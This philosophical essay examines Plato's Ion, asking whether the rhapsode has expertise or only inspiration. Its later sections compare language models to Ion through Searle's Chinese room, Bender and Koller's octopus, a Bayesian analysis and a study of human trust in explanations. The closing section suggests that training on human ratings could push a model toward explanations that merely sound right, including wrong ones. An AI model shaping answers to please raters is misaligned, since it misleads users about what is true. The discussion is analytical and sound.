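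Performance requires skill too. According to *The Rhapsode in Classical Athens*, rhapsodes could be almost indistinguishable from actors in voice, dress and gesture, except that they wore no masks. Duvoisin argues that Ion's description of his work makes him seem far from possessed. Ion's eyes fill with tears and his hair stands on end as he performs, yet he keeps watching the crowd. Duvoisin thinks this control shows at least some of the marks of an expertise. Baltzly adds that Ion probably trained for years and could train someone else. If his ability came only from a god, it would be hard to explain why people had to learn it from other rhapsodes.

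Training alone does not prove expertise, as Baltzly acknowledges. In the *Gorgias*, cooks also learn by apprenticeship, but they have only a knack. Ion's power to make people cry might be a knack of the same kind. He could answer by explaining why a pause brings tears in one place but not in another, but Socrates never asks him to. Socrates also never calls rhapsody a knack in the *Ion*, and since Plato thinks a knack aims only at pleasure, Baltzly infers that Plato thought rhapsody could do some good. An inference from silence is weak, but Socrates never does examine Ion's skill as a performer, because all his arguments are about Ion's claim to interpret Homer.

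### Meaning and accuracy

Even when discussing interpretation, Socrates moves from what Homer means to whether Homer is right about chariot driving. Duvoisin grants that an expert driver is the better judge of that, and that a rhapsode could judge it only by learning to drive. But in Duvoisin's view this has little bearing on what rhapsodes know, because poets do more than report facts. A poem may need some accuracy, but accuracy is hardly its purpose. Duvoisin quotes the scholar Kathleen Freeman's remark that reciting technical details in an ordinary fisherman's language "would empty the theatre in five minutes".

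Baltzly suggests that Ion may not have noticed the change because the Greek phrase for "speaking well" can describe both good instruction in chariot racing and a good portrayal of a father advising his son before a race. He compares this with the attack on painters in Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates treats a painter of couches as someone pretending to be a carpenter. But the painter wanted to make a picture of a couch, which takes a different skill from making one.

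Interpretation and fact-checking can still affect each other. Suppose a charioteer told us that anyone who followed Nestor's advice would smash a wheel. We would have to ask whether Homer had made a mistake or had meant Nestor to sound like an old man who overrates his wisdom. The charioteer could not settle that question, because the answer depends on how Homer treats Nestor elsewhere. But without the charioteer, a rhapsode might never have thought to ask it. So an interpreter who knows nothing about driving can understand much of the scene but may miss things a better-informed reader would see.

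Fendt, in *Ion: Plato's Defense of Poetry*, goes further and questions whether poems are about the subjects of trades at all. Fendt quotes the French philosopher Simone Weil, who wrote that the real subject of the *Iliad* is might, and adds that slaves know this subject as well as generals do. This is a good reason not to divide the poem among charioteers and doctors, but it doesn't help Ion much. If everyone who has suffered violence understands the *Iliad*, it's unclear what a rhapsode knows that they don't. Duvoisin's account of the seer's passages has the same difficulty, because it holds that any of us can grasp the significance of those passages.

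Fendt's other suggestion, that Ion's discipline is words, helps Ion more. Ion has spent years on Homer's words, unlike most people who have suffered violence. Fendt also observes that Socrates never asks Ion what his discipline is about. Socrates begins his long speech about inspiration at the point where we would expect that question.

If Ion does claim expertise in words, however, the range argument applies again, because someone who knows how Homer builds a speech ought to be able to say something about how Hesiod builds one. Fendt compares an actor who performs only Shakespeare with a Shakespeare scholar. The actor can reasonably say he doesn't know whether Shakespeare and Ben Jonson ever say the same thing, but the scholar should have plenty to say about it. Some of what Ion knows may well apply only to Homer, such as how Achilles talks in different parts of the *Iliad*. But Ion ranks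 himself with the scholars, so his silence about Hesiod still counts against him as an interpreter, though it is little evidence of how good a performer he is.

### What a person should say

Ion comes closest to this defense at 540b, when he claims to know what is fitting for different kinds of people to say. Later Greek critics judged Homer by this standard. In Book 6 of the *Iliad*, Andromache begs her husband Hector not to return to the battlefield, and tells him to station his men by the fig tree, where the city wall is easiest to climb. Ancient commentators marked these lines as suspect, partly because they thought it unsuitable for Andromache to play the general. A general could say whether the wall needed more men at that point, but he would not know, as a general, whether a frightened wife would talk like this.

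The commentators may have been wrong, since Andromache could be looking for any excuse to keep her husband near the wall. A rhapsode has to decide, because he would say the lines differently as shrewd advice than as a plea. As Duvoisin argues, performers cannot help working out an interpretation to guide them, and interpreters have to imagine the tone in which a character speaks.

Socrates' examples of the pilot, the doctor, the cowherd and the spinner refute the claim that a rhapsode always knows best what a ruler, a slave or a woman should say, but Ion does not need such a strong claim. Socrates asked him which kinds of passage a rhapsode can judge better than anyone else (539e), and one kind would be enough. To refute Ion's answer, Socrates would have to show that what a person should say always depends on knowledge of some trade, but he has chosen only cases in which it does.

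Even the commander of a ship in a storm is a less certain example than Ion admits. In Book 12 of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus sails toward the monster Scylla, knowing she will eat six of his men. He encourages the crew by reminding them that they escaped from the Cyclops, and orders the helmsman to steer clear of the surf. He does not mention Scylla, because he is afraid the men will stop rowing and hide. A pilot can judge the order to the helmsman, but knowing how to steer does not equip him to judge whether a commander should hide such a danger from his crew.

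Duvoisin finds another resemblance between Ion and a general encouraging his men. The general voices the soldiers' fears without quite sharing them, and displays the confidence he wants them to feel, much as Ion displays the emotion he wants his audience to feel. If this is right, performing gave Ion some basis for his claim about generals' speeches.

It is less clear what kind of knowledge Ion's answer describes. Knowing what befits a slave or a ruler might mean knowing what Homer and his listeners expected such a person to say, or what such a person really ought to say. Baltzly takes the second meaning, describing Ion's answer as knowledge of a person's station and its duties. In a footnote, Baltzly credits Norman Mooradian with the suggestion that Homer's generals gave the Greeks a model of the ranks of society and what each deserved. Baltzly wonders, though, whether such ideas suited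 a cosmopolitan city like Athens.

A scene in Book 2 of the *Iliad* illustrates the difference between the two meanings. A common soldier named Thersites accuses King Agamemnon of greed, and Odysseus beats him for it while the army laughs. A rhapsode could explain why Homer's audience would think that a subject should not speak this way to a ruler. He could also point out that Achilles makes much the same complaint in Book 1 and that nobody beats him. But knowing the poem, however well, is not enough to know whether an Athenian citizen should keep quiet about a greedy commander. Socrates' examples do not refute Ion if Ion means that he knows what people expect of Homer's characters, but if he means that he knows how people ought to speak, he needs an argument that he never gives.

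### How much Socrates grants

Socrates may accept that rhapsodes have some skill. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *Janaway, Images of Excellence* (1996) explains that in the philosopher Christopher Janaway's reading, set out in *Images of Excellence*, Socrates does not deny the common-sense view that being a poet or a rhapsode is a form of expertise. He denies that this expertise is "the true source of the beauty of good poetry or rhapsody".

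On this reading, training could explain how Ion remembers thousands of lines and makes himself heard by a large crowd. But his rivals at the Panathenaea can presumably do these things too, so something else must explain why one is better than the rest. Fendt sees a similar problem in poetry, where a poem can follow all the rules of the art and still fail to move anyone. Both inspired poems and bad ones often break the rules.

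The dialogue's wording gives Janaway some support. Socrates speaks of "the rhapsode's art" throughout the specialist argument, and when he introduces the inspiration account, he denies only that art makes Ion speak well about Homer (533d). The ending is harder to reconcile with this reading, because Socrates contrasts being divine with being an "artistic" praiser of Homer (542b). A defender of Janaway could reply that praising Homer is only part of a rhapsode's work. If so, Ion may have a real expertise, but it is not why people admire him.

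### Praise and truth

Socrates still has a good reply, because Ion does more than interpret Homer. Ion describes his work as praising Homer (536d), and Aikin asks how anyone could know that Homer gives good advice on a subject without separately knowing that subject. A rhapsode who cannot drive a chariot could avoid this problem by praising Nestor's speech as a portrait of an anxious father and letting charioteers judge the driving advice, but Ion does not limit himself in this way.

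That restraint might have weakened a rhapsode's authority. Capuccino (2011), in *Plato's Ion and the Ethics of Praise*, describes the rhapsode as the authorized keeper of Homer's wisdom and the living voice that passes it on. It concludes that the ethics of praise is essentially incompatible with philosophy. This seems plausible, since a man whose profession is to praise Homer has little reason to look for Homer's mistakes. People who came to learn how to live might also have been disappointed to hear that Ion could tell them only what Homer meant.

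### A reformed craft of interpretation

Baltzly argues that Plato had a better kind of rhapsode in mind, one who would use poetry to make people good. To show what Ion lacks, Baltzly imagines a soldier called Theaetetus who stands firm in battle because he has heard Ion praise the hero Diomedes for bravery. On Baltzly's reading of the *Iliad*, Diomedes stood firm because he knew he had nothing to fear. If Ion praised Diomedes without explaining this, Theaetetus may stand firm when he ought to retreat. The better rhapsode would understand courage itself and know how a poem was likely to affect its listeners.

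Few people have such knowledge, and Baltzly finds a method in Plato's dialogues for those who don't. In Book 1 of the *Republic*, Socrates considers the poet Simonides' saying that justice means giving people what they are due. One interpretation is that we should help our friends and harm our enemies. Socrates argues that harming people makes them worse, which justice could not do, and concludes that Simonides cannot have meant this. He treats each interpretation as a hypothesis about justice and discards it if it is false.

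This may be a good way to learn about justice, but it is a doubtful way to find out what Simonides meant, since poets can be wrong. Baltzly considers a similar objection, that Plato's ideal critic uses an author's words without caring enough about the author's intentions. The reformed craft therefore differs from the expertise Ion could have claimed, because it requires knowing a poem's subject, while Ion's best defense is that he can interpret a poem without being an expert in its subject.

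Trivigno also thinks Plato left room for a better way of treating poetry, though not for rhapsody as an expertise. In a summary of the book *Plato's Ion*, Trivigno argues that audiences are entirely passive whether they regard poets as experts or as inspired, and that Plato wanted them to engage with poems critically. They could then find some truths in a poem without treating the poet as an authority. Verity, who reviewed the book for the charity Classics for All, found the meaning of "critical engagement" not absolutely clear. Verity also notes Trivigno's conclusion that interpreting poetry requires a philosopher, which would leave Ion with no role as an interpreter.

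Baltzly imagines two critics who know a great deal about the Christian tradition of writing on death and the last judgment, but still disagree about a passage in Milton's *Paradise Lost*. He thinks Plato would reply that they lack the knowledge that matters, which is knowledge of death, vice and the afterlife themselves. But the critics can say which doctrines Milton inherited and where he departed from them, and other scholars can check their claims against the texts. This is real knowledge of what people have written about the afterlife, and a critic can have it without knowing whether there is an afterlife.

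In the same way, a person can be an expert in what people say about a subject without being an expert in the subject. A rhapsode might explain Homer's chariot race well and have no idea how to drive. If a copyist wrote that Antilochus should goad the left-hand horse, the rhapsode might correct him because he remembers the line. A charioteer who had never heard it could correct the mistake because he knows which horse has farther to run.

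## The account from inspiration: good words without knowledge in the speaker

Ion never claims an expertise limited to what people say about a subject, so his success still needs an explanation. Socrates offers one between the range argument and the specialist argument (533d–536d). He says that Ion speaks well about Homer because a divine power moves him, and that Ion doesn't need to know what he is talking about.

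### The magnet and the rings

Socrates compares this power to a magnet, which attracts an iron ring and gives the ring the power to attract another, so that a long chain can hang from one stone. In the same way, the Muse inspires a poet, the poet inspires a rhapsode, and the rhapsode moves the audience, who are the last ring. Different poets hang from different Muses. Some performers hang from the legendary singers Orpheus and Musaeus, but most, including Ion, hang from Homer (536b).

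A ring in the magnetic chain really does hold up the one below it, so Socrates can admit that Ion's success is real. The image also explains why Ion has plenty to say about Homer and nothing about Hesiod, since he hangs from Homer and no other poet. He doesn't choose when to wake up or doze off. Socrates compares him to the Corybantes, ecstatic worshippers who respond only to the tune of the god who possesses them (536c).

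Socrates says the same of poets. Each composes well in only one kind of verse, such as epic or choral hymns, and badly in the rest, whereas a poet who worked by art could compose well in all of them (534c). But narrow practice would also produce narrow ability, and Ion says he has worked hard on Homer. He also has more control than a magnetized ring does. Koeppe points out in *What Is Wrong with the Rhapsode?* (2007) that Ion starts and stops reciting deliberately and for reasons.

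### Tynnichus and his one good hymn

As proof, Socrates cites Tynnichus of Chalcis, who composed only one poem worth mentioning, a hymn that everybody sang and that was almost the finest they had. Tynnichus himself called it "an invention of the Muses". Socrates thinks the god sang the best song through the worst poet so that nobody would mistake such poems for human work (534d–e).

If Tynnichus had known how to compose hymns, we would expect him to have written more than one good one. His case therefore shows that a single excellent work is poor evidence of expertise in its author. The case is much weaker evidence that a god inspired him, because a bad poet who keeps writing may get lucky once. Homer, by contrast, composed thousands of admired lines, as we would expect of an expert.

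*Plato's Ion as an Ethical Performance* quotes a complaint by the classicist Gerald Else that Socrates has only "negatively inferred" inspiration from Ion's failure to account for what he does. The complaint is fair. Socrates has argued that Ion's success does not come from expertise, but he has not ruled out luck, practice or a good memory.

### Interpreters of interpreters

Ion likes the speech and says it touches his soul. He agrees that good poets interpret the gods, that rhapsodes interpret the poets, and that rhapsodes are therefore "interpreters of interpreters" (535a). Konstan, in *Plato's Ion and the Psychoanalytic Theory*, observes that Socrates does not clearly separate two senses of "interpret". A pianist interprets a Mozart concerto by playing it, while a critic interprets a poem by saying what it means.

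The magnet image fits the pianist's kind of interpretation better. When Ion recites, he passes on words that came to him from Homer, as a ring passes on the pull of the stone. But his comments on Homer are not in Homer, and he boasts that nobody else has ever had so many fine ones, so Socrates would have to say that the god supplies these too.

Ion seems to distinguish performing Homer from praising him. He readily admits that he is not in his right mind when he performs a sad or frightening scene (535d), but he doubts that Socrates could convince him that he is "possessed and mad" when he praises Homer. He adds that Socrates would not believe it either if he heard Ion speak about Homer (536d).

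### Whether Plato means it

Readers have disagreed for centuries about whether Plato believed any of this. According to Trivigno, the ancient philosopher Proclus, the Renaissance scholar Marsilio Ficino and German Romantics such as Schelling took the passage as sincere praise of poetry. The English poet Shelley translated the *Ion* in 1821 and thought it would answer his friend Thomas Love Peacock's charge that poetry was useless.

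Other readers think Plato is making fun of poets. Else took the talk of divinity as sarcasm from a "preacher of reason" who considered poets and their interpreters wholly irrational. *Plato's Ion as an Ethical Performance* finds the irony gentler and treats it as a way to teach readers to know their own limits by showing them a man unaware of his.

Trivigno's view lies between these. He reads the speech as a parody of how poets thought of themselves, but since inspiration comes up in so many other dialogues, he also thinks Plato saw some truth in the idea. The *Ion* differs from those dialogues in how passive it makes the poet, and Trivigno thinks Plato might have accepted a more sober version of inspiration.

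The text supports reading the speech as parody. Socrates attributes its most extravagant part to the poets, who say they gather their songs like bees from honey-flowing springs in the Muses' gardens, and he solemnly adds that this is true (534a–b). The *Apology* is harder to reconcile with a purely sarcastic reading, because there Socrates tells a jury in earnest that poets compose by inspiration.

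The speaker does not know what he is talking about whether Plato is sincere about inspiration or mocking it, so the dispute matters less for Ion's claim to knowledge than for the value of poetry. The words are a god's and deserve reverence if Plato is sincere, but they may be worth very little if he is mocking.

### Seers who keep their wits

Socrates assumes that a person who speaks by inspiration does not speak by expertise, although he counts seers among both the inspired and the experts.

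Landry discusses a way to reconcile expertise with inspiration that Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith proposed in 1993. The Pythia, the priestess who gave the oracles at Delphi, might have had a modest expertise in entering the inspired state, after which the god took over. A rhapsode's training could work similarly.

Landry accepts this for the Pythia but thinks that other seers, such as Theoclymenus, keep their wits. When one of the suitors calls him mad, Theoclymenus answers that his mind is sound. Landry's other example is Diotima, the seer in Plato's *Symposium* who teaches Socrates about love, corrects his mistakes and argues for her position. She is a less certain case, since Plato never says that her teaching came to her in a vision. Landry concludes that Socrates gives Ion a false choice between expertise and possession.

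Where an idea came from seems to be a separate matter from whether someone can judge it. A mathematician might dream of a proof, then check every step when she wakes and know that it is correct, even though it came to her without effort. So even if a god did put Ion's comments into his head, Socrates would still need to show that Ion cannot tell the good ones from the bad.

Landry, like Duvoisin, takes the fact that Ion watches the crowd closely as a sign that no god has taken over his mind. But it shows only that Ion knows how his listeners are reacting, which doesn't help him judge whether Homer is right.

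### Poets who could not explain their poems

Socrates describes something closer to a test of inspired speakers in Plato's *Apology* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1914), his speech at his trial. He says he took the poets the poems they seemed to have worked on most carefully and asked what they meant. Almost everyone present, he reports, could have explained the poems better than the poets could (22b). He concluded that poets compose by nature and inspiration, like prophets, who say many fine things but know nothing about them.

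We hear neither the questions nor the answers, and a poet might reasonably refuse to put a poem into other words. If the report is accurate, though, people can produce excellent work without being able to explain it. Ion's case is different because he is supposed to be good at explaining. Socrates infers a lack of wisdom from a failure to explain. It doesn't follow that anyone who explains well is wise, and Socrates never says that the bystanders were wise.

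Socrates adds that their poetry made the poets think they were the wisest of people in other matters too. This sounds like Ion's claim to be the best general in Greece. But Socrates found the same fault in the craftsmen he questioned, and he grants that they did know their crafts (22d). So Ion's foolishness about generalship is weak evidence about how well he understands Homer.

### True opinion and the road to Larisa

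In the *Ion*, Socrates calls the inspired poets' words fine and precious but does not say they are true. Trivigno notes that the inspiration account concentrates on the beauty of poetry and leaves out its content. Socrates goes further in Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), saying that soothsayers "utter many a true thing when inspired" but have no knowledge of what they say (99c).

Earlier in the *Meno*, Socrates explains how someone can be right without knowing. A man who has never been to Larisa, but has a correct opinion about which road leads there, will guide travelers just as well as a man who knows the way (97a–b). The travelers cannot tell from arriving safely which kind of guide they had.

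Meno wonders why anyone should then prize knowledge more highly than true opinion. Socrates replies that true opinions are like the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless someone tied them down. A true opinion does as much good as knowledge while it stays, but it tends not to stay until a person ties it down by working out why it is true (97d–98a). Suppose a confident stranger tells the guide that he has taken the wrong turning. If the guide has only an opinion, he may well give it up, but if he knows why the road is right, he can explain the stranger's mistake.

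Socrates also says that Themistocles and other successful Athenian statesmen could not make others like themselves, and he takes this as a sign that they governed by good opinion and not by knowledge (99b). He proposes to call them divine, along with the soothsayers and poets.

### Learning from a speaker who does not know

*Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman, 2019) describes the natural view that we learn from what people tell us because they have knowledge to pass on. On this view, an audience could not learn from an inspired speaker who lacked knowledge, even if the speaker's words were true.

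The philosopher Jennifer Lackey challenged this view with an imaginary teacher called Stella. Carter and Nickel quote the case in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*. Stella is a devout creationist who teaches fourth grade. She recognizes that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her beliefs, but considers it her duty to teach what the evidence supports. She prepares reliable notes from reliable books and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. They believe her and now seem to know this, but Stella does not know it because she does not believe it.

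Lackey concludes that listeners learn from a speaker's words, not from the speaker's beliefs. She calls this the statement view of testimony, according to *Learning from Words*, a review of her book in Philosophy Now. On this view, the reliability of the statements is what matters.

Paul Faulkner objects that Stella's pupils still depend on someone who knows, such as the scientists behind her books. Carter and Nickel reply with a case in which nobody in the chain knows. Three religious physicists each expect to show that a certain particle cannot be observed, but they find it, and the finding conflicts with their faith. One publishes the result, and the other two repeat the experiment and approve the paper. None of them believes the result, but when Stella teaches it to a physics class, her students seem to learn that the particle exists, because the experiments are sound whatever the experimenters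 believe.

These cases show that a speaker can say reliable things without knowledge, but not that a speaker can do so without understanding. Stella lacks only belief in evolution. She presumably understands the theory quite well, and could answer a pupil's question, apply it to another species and correct an error in the textbook.

Another of Carter and Nickel's examples is closer to Ion's position. Rupert has lost his voice and cannot get his laptop online, so his eight-year-old son Ian telephones the internet provider and repeats its instructions to his father. Ian does not understand them, but Rupert uses them to fix the connection. Some philosophers would call this hearsay and not testimony, since Ian does no more than an answering machine would, but Rupert has still learned what to do.

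Ian's words are only as good as the instructions he hears and his memory of them. If he says "left" where the technician said "right", he won't notice, and if the router shows a light that nobody has mentioned, he has to ask the technician again. So a speaker can be reliable without understanding the subject, as long as someone else supplies the right answer and the speaker repeats it accurately. When a listener needs an answer that nobody has supplied, the speaker has to understand the subject or find someone who does. The same would hold if the speaker were a language model trained on human writing.

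Koeppe applies similar reasoning to the rhapsode. If the gods never err or lie, if rhapsodes repeat their truths without distortion, and if the listeners know all this, they can learn from a man who has no knowledge himself. Koeppe doubts that these conditions hold, and the *Ion* gives further reasons for doubt. Homer and Hesiod say different things about divination (531b), and if they contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, even if both were inspired. Ion also boasts of how well he has "embellished" Homer (530d), which conflicts with repeating him without distortion. His income depends on making people cry, which he might do as easily with a falsehood.

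### Tears without knowledge

Socrates says that a poet cannot compose until "his mind is no longer in him" (534b), but he does not treat inspired people as unconscious instruments. When Ion describes the tears and terror he feels as he performs, Socrates believes him. He finds it strange that a man should weep when he has lost none of his finery, or feel afraid in front of a friendly crowd (535d).

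Socrates allows Ion vivid experience in the same speech in which he denies him knowledge. He questions whether Ion can judge what he says, not whether Ion has thoughts and feelings, and feelings do not settle that question. Ion may weep for King Priam whenever he performs the scene and still be unable to say whether Homer is right about kings. The audience weeps too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that listeners may come away believing they have learned something about war or the gods.

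Koeppe argues that inspiration takes away Ion's ability to step back and evaluate his beliefs and desires, though he still has them and acts on them. Knowledge requires some of this ability, because a person has to see how one belief supports another. Koeppe imagines someone who believes that a reactor has leaked radioactivity and notices that the Geiger counter in his hand is ticking wildly, but has no idea that the two are connected. The ticking is good evidence for his belief, but he cannot use it.

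Inspiration explains how Ion could feel strongly while knowing little. As Koeppe acknowledges, this explanation works only if he is inspired whenever he deals with Homer. But Ion must also have spent many hours preparing his comments without an audience, and presumably without tears, and Socrates never asks about that preparation.

### "Dishonest" or "divine"

At the end of the dialogue, Socrates asks Ion to choose between the two explanations (541e–542b). If Ion has expertise, he is dishonest, because he promised to display it and then refused. If he speaks well about Homer without knowledge, because the poet possesses him, he has done nothing wrong and is divine.

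The charge of dishonesty is unfair, since Ion has offered to display his talents and Socrates has put him off. Socrates has a better complaint, that Ion will not tell him what his skill covers, but a person can have a skill and be bad at describing it without being dishonest.

Ion might also have neither expertise nor divine inspiration. Years of practice could have given him a knack for talking about Homer, which he sincerely mistakes for knowledge. *Plato's Ion as an Ethical Performance* describes him similarly, as a man who makes absurd claims because he does not know his own limits.

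The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out other answers Ion could give. He could say that he knows about human life in general rather than any trade, or that he knows how to create moving images of things he does not understand. He could also say that Homer knows about these subjects even though he himself does not, but Socrates would then ask how he can tell that Homer knows.

Ion considers none of these. Socrates has asked only which of the two he would rather be called, and Ion answers that it is "far nobler to be called divine", without claiming that the description is true.

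## The case that a language model is in Ion's position

At the end of the dialogue, Ion can speak well about Homer but cannot claim to know what he is talking about. Sceptics think language models are in much the same position. On this view, a model's explanations read well because people who understood the subjects wrote its training text, but the model understands nothing that it explains.

### Comparisons with the dialogue

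Kiaris (2023), in *The Chinese room argument in Plato's Ion*, likens Ion to the man in the Chinese room, a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). The man knows no Chinese, but he has a manual that lets him answer questions in Chinese well enough to pass for a speaker. Kiaris argues that Ion similarly passes for an expert on Homer and makes his audience cry without understanding the poems. Kiaris would change "interpreters of interpreters" (535a) to "translators of interpreters", because a translator need not appreciate what he translates.

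On this reading, Socrates is criticizing the reciter, not the poet. Kiaris supposes that Homer could have answered the questions about chariots, medicine and fishing, since otherwise he would not have written about them. That is doubtful, because Socrates says that poets are out of their minds too. But a sceptic about language models can still use the distinction between reciter and poet. The people who wrote the training text may have understood what they wrote, even if the model does not.

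Two details of the dialogue count against the comparison with the room. Kiaris thinks Ion is unmoved while his listeners cry, but Ion says that his own eyes fill with tears (535c). Ion also speaks Greek, and he knows what horses and onions are, though he lacks the skill to race horses or prescribe onions. The man in the room is far more ignorant than Ion, because he cannot tell the Chinese word for "horse" from the word for "onion".

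Kiaris does not discuss language models, but a post on a personal blog, *Socrates in the Cloud* (2025), makes the comparison: "Like the rhapsode, the language model does not understand what it says." This is only an analogy, and a sceptic still needs a reason to think that the model produces its words without understanding them.

### Searle's Chinese room

Searle was writing about a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Anyone who hears this knows that he didn't eat the hamburger, though the story never says so. Schank's program could answer such questions too, and some researchers concluded that it understood the stories. Searle's thought experiment is a reply to them:

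1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules in English, which tell him what Chinese symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, they call the second batch a story, the third batch questions and the symbols he hands back answers. They call the rules a program.
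5. He becomes so good at following the rules that his answers look just like a native speaker's.
6. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

The Chinese and English answers look equally good from outside the room, but Searle understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He has everything a computer would have by running the program. So running the program is not enough for a computer to understand the stories either.

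One common reply is that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders can say that the memorized rules might produce an understanding that the man cannot notice. Searle finds this absurd, because the Chinese part of the man would know only which squiggle follows which. But the two sides disagree about whether it would know more than that.

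Searle thought the argument worked against any computer program, and people still use it. *Do Androids Dream?* (2025), an essay Quillette published after Searle died that September, applies it to current AI.

However, Socrates could not have used this argument to expose anyone, because Searle assumes that the Chinese answers are perfect. The man could explain Nestor's advice in Chinese, adapt it to a course that turns right and correct a copyist who had confused the two horses. If understanding is the ability to use, extend and correct what one explains, something in the room understands a great deal. But by "understanding" Searle means knowing what the words mean, and the man does not know what any of the Chinese words mean. If someone passed him a note in Chinese warning that the room was on fire, he could reply with thanks and still not know that he should leave.

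### Bender and Koller's octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning, and that a hard enough conversation would show this. Form is anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs, each containing an expression and a communicative intent that people can use it to convey. "Open the window!", for example, is paired with the intent that the listener open a window. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. Intents concern things outside language, so a system trained only on expressions has no way to learn which intents go with them. The psychologist Stevan Harnad made a similar point about trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary whose definitions are all in Chinese.

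In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages by an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

At first A notices nothing, because the messages are small talk and a reply only needs to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say that A alone gives this reply its meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, and the octopus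 cannot help.

The catapult message is the closest to Ion's case. A assumes that whoever writes English sentences means something by them, and Ion's listeners may assume that a man who speaks so well about war must know about war. But the octopus is worse off than Ion, because Ion has at least seen some of the things he speaks about, such as horses.

The bear example is less convincing than it used to be. In 2019 Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. A sceptic can reply that the octopus learned only from two people's chat, while a model's training text includes survival manuals. But if a system needs only enough text to pass the test, the test cannot show whether the system has learned meaning.

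The argument also covers fewer systems than it used to. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system that learns only by predicting text. In another example, their model learns from Java programs without seeing what the programs do when they run. Developers now train many models on images as well as text, and reward them for writing programs that pass tests. These models have more than form to learn from, though it is unclear how much meaning they could learn this way.

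### The argument from evidence

A sceptic only has to argue that a model would probably produce a good explanation whether or not it understood the subject. This does not require proving that models cannot understand anything.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes an extreme case that the philosopher Ned Block imagined. A large and clever team writes, in advance, the best reply to anything a judge might ask, and a machine now known as Blockhead looks the replies up. Its explanations would be excellent, but they would be evidence only of the team's understanding. Nobody could build Blockhead, because there are too many possible conversations, and language models do not look up complete replies. But their training text contains many explanations of almost every well-known subject. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, adds that developers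 have recently trained models on extensive examples of written reasoning.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let U mean that the speaker understands the subject, and E that the speaker gives a good explanation of it. Then:

P(U | E) = P(E | U) × P(U) / [P(E | U) × P(U) + P(E | not U) × P(not U)]

Suppose we are 50% confident that a person understands tides, and that people explain tides well 90% of the time if they understand them and 10% of the time if they don't. After a good explanation, our confidence should rise to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. Suppose we are also 50% confident that a model understands tides, but that it would explain them well 95% of the time if it did and 80% of the time if it didn't. A good explanation should then raise our confidence only to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.40), or about 54%. How much our confidence should rise depends on the ratio between the two chances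 of a good explanation, which is 9 for the person and about 1.2 for the model.

All the figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The table adds two more cases, again starting from 50%.

| Speaker | Chance of a good explanation with understanding | Chance without understanding | Ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person explaining in their own words | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 90% |
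| Person who has memorized commentaries | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Model, on a subject common in its training text | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 54% |
| Model, on a subject missing from its training text | 0.70 | 0.15 | 4.7 | 82% |

Ion could be the person who has memorized commentaries, if he got his remarks from other interpreters. The argument therefore applies to any speaker, human or machine, that can get good explanations from somewhere else.

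The argument also doesn't show that models lack understanding, since even the weak evidence in the tides example slightly raises our confidence that the model understands. A bad explanation would be stronger evidence. With the same figures, a model that understood tides would explain them badly 5% of the time, compared with 20% for one that didn't, so a bad explanation should lower our confidence from 50% to 20%. Socrates also relies mostly on failures, such as Ion's silence about Hesiod.

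The sceptic's weakest assumption is the 80%. It is plausible for tides but much less so for a poem someone wrote this morning, and models have produced new mathematical proofs, which they could not have copied from their training text. Højer gives a more general reason to doubt models, which is that they only calculate probabilities for the next token. Their apparent reasoning therefore reflects regularities in their training data, and nothing guarantees that it will be logically consistent. This is a good reason to check a model's reasoning, but a pocket calculator also only calculates, and it does arithmetic very reliably. We need experiments to find out how often a model would explain something well without understanding it.

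### The effect on the audience

Ion's income depends on making his audience cry, and training on human ratings may make a language model's output depend on people's reactions in a similar way. If raters prefer explanations that sound right, the model will produce more of them, including some that are wrong.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how explanations affect people's confidence. They showed each of 301 people in the United States a model's answers to 40 questions (from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o) and asked how likely each answer was to be right. For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. Some responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not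 sure".

People trusted answers with long explanations most, answers with short ones less, and answers without explanations least. The results for long and short explanations were 25 times as probable if length affected confidence as if it didn't (a Bayes factor of 25). But the longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the chance that a person would be more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.50 for guessing. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

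These models are old, but the result is about how people judge explanations. The models' probabilities for their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59. The probabilities therefore held useful information about which answers were doubtful, and the explanations failed to convey most of it. Ion differs from the models here, because he gives no sign of having any such information about his own remarks.

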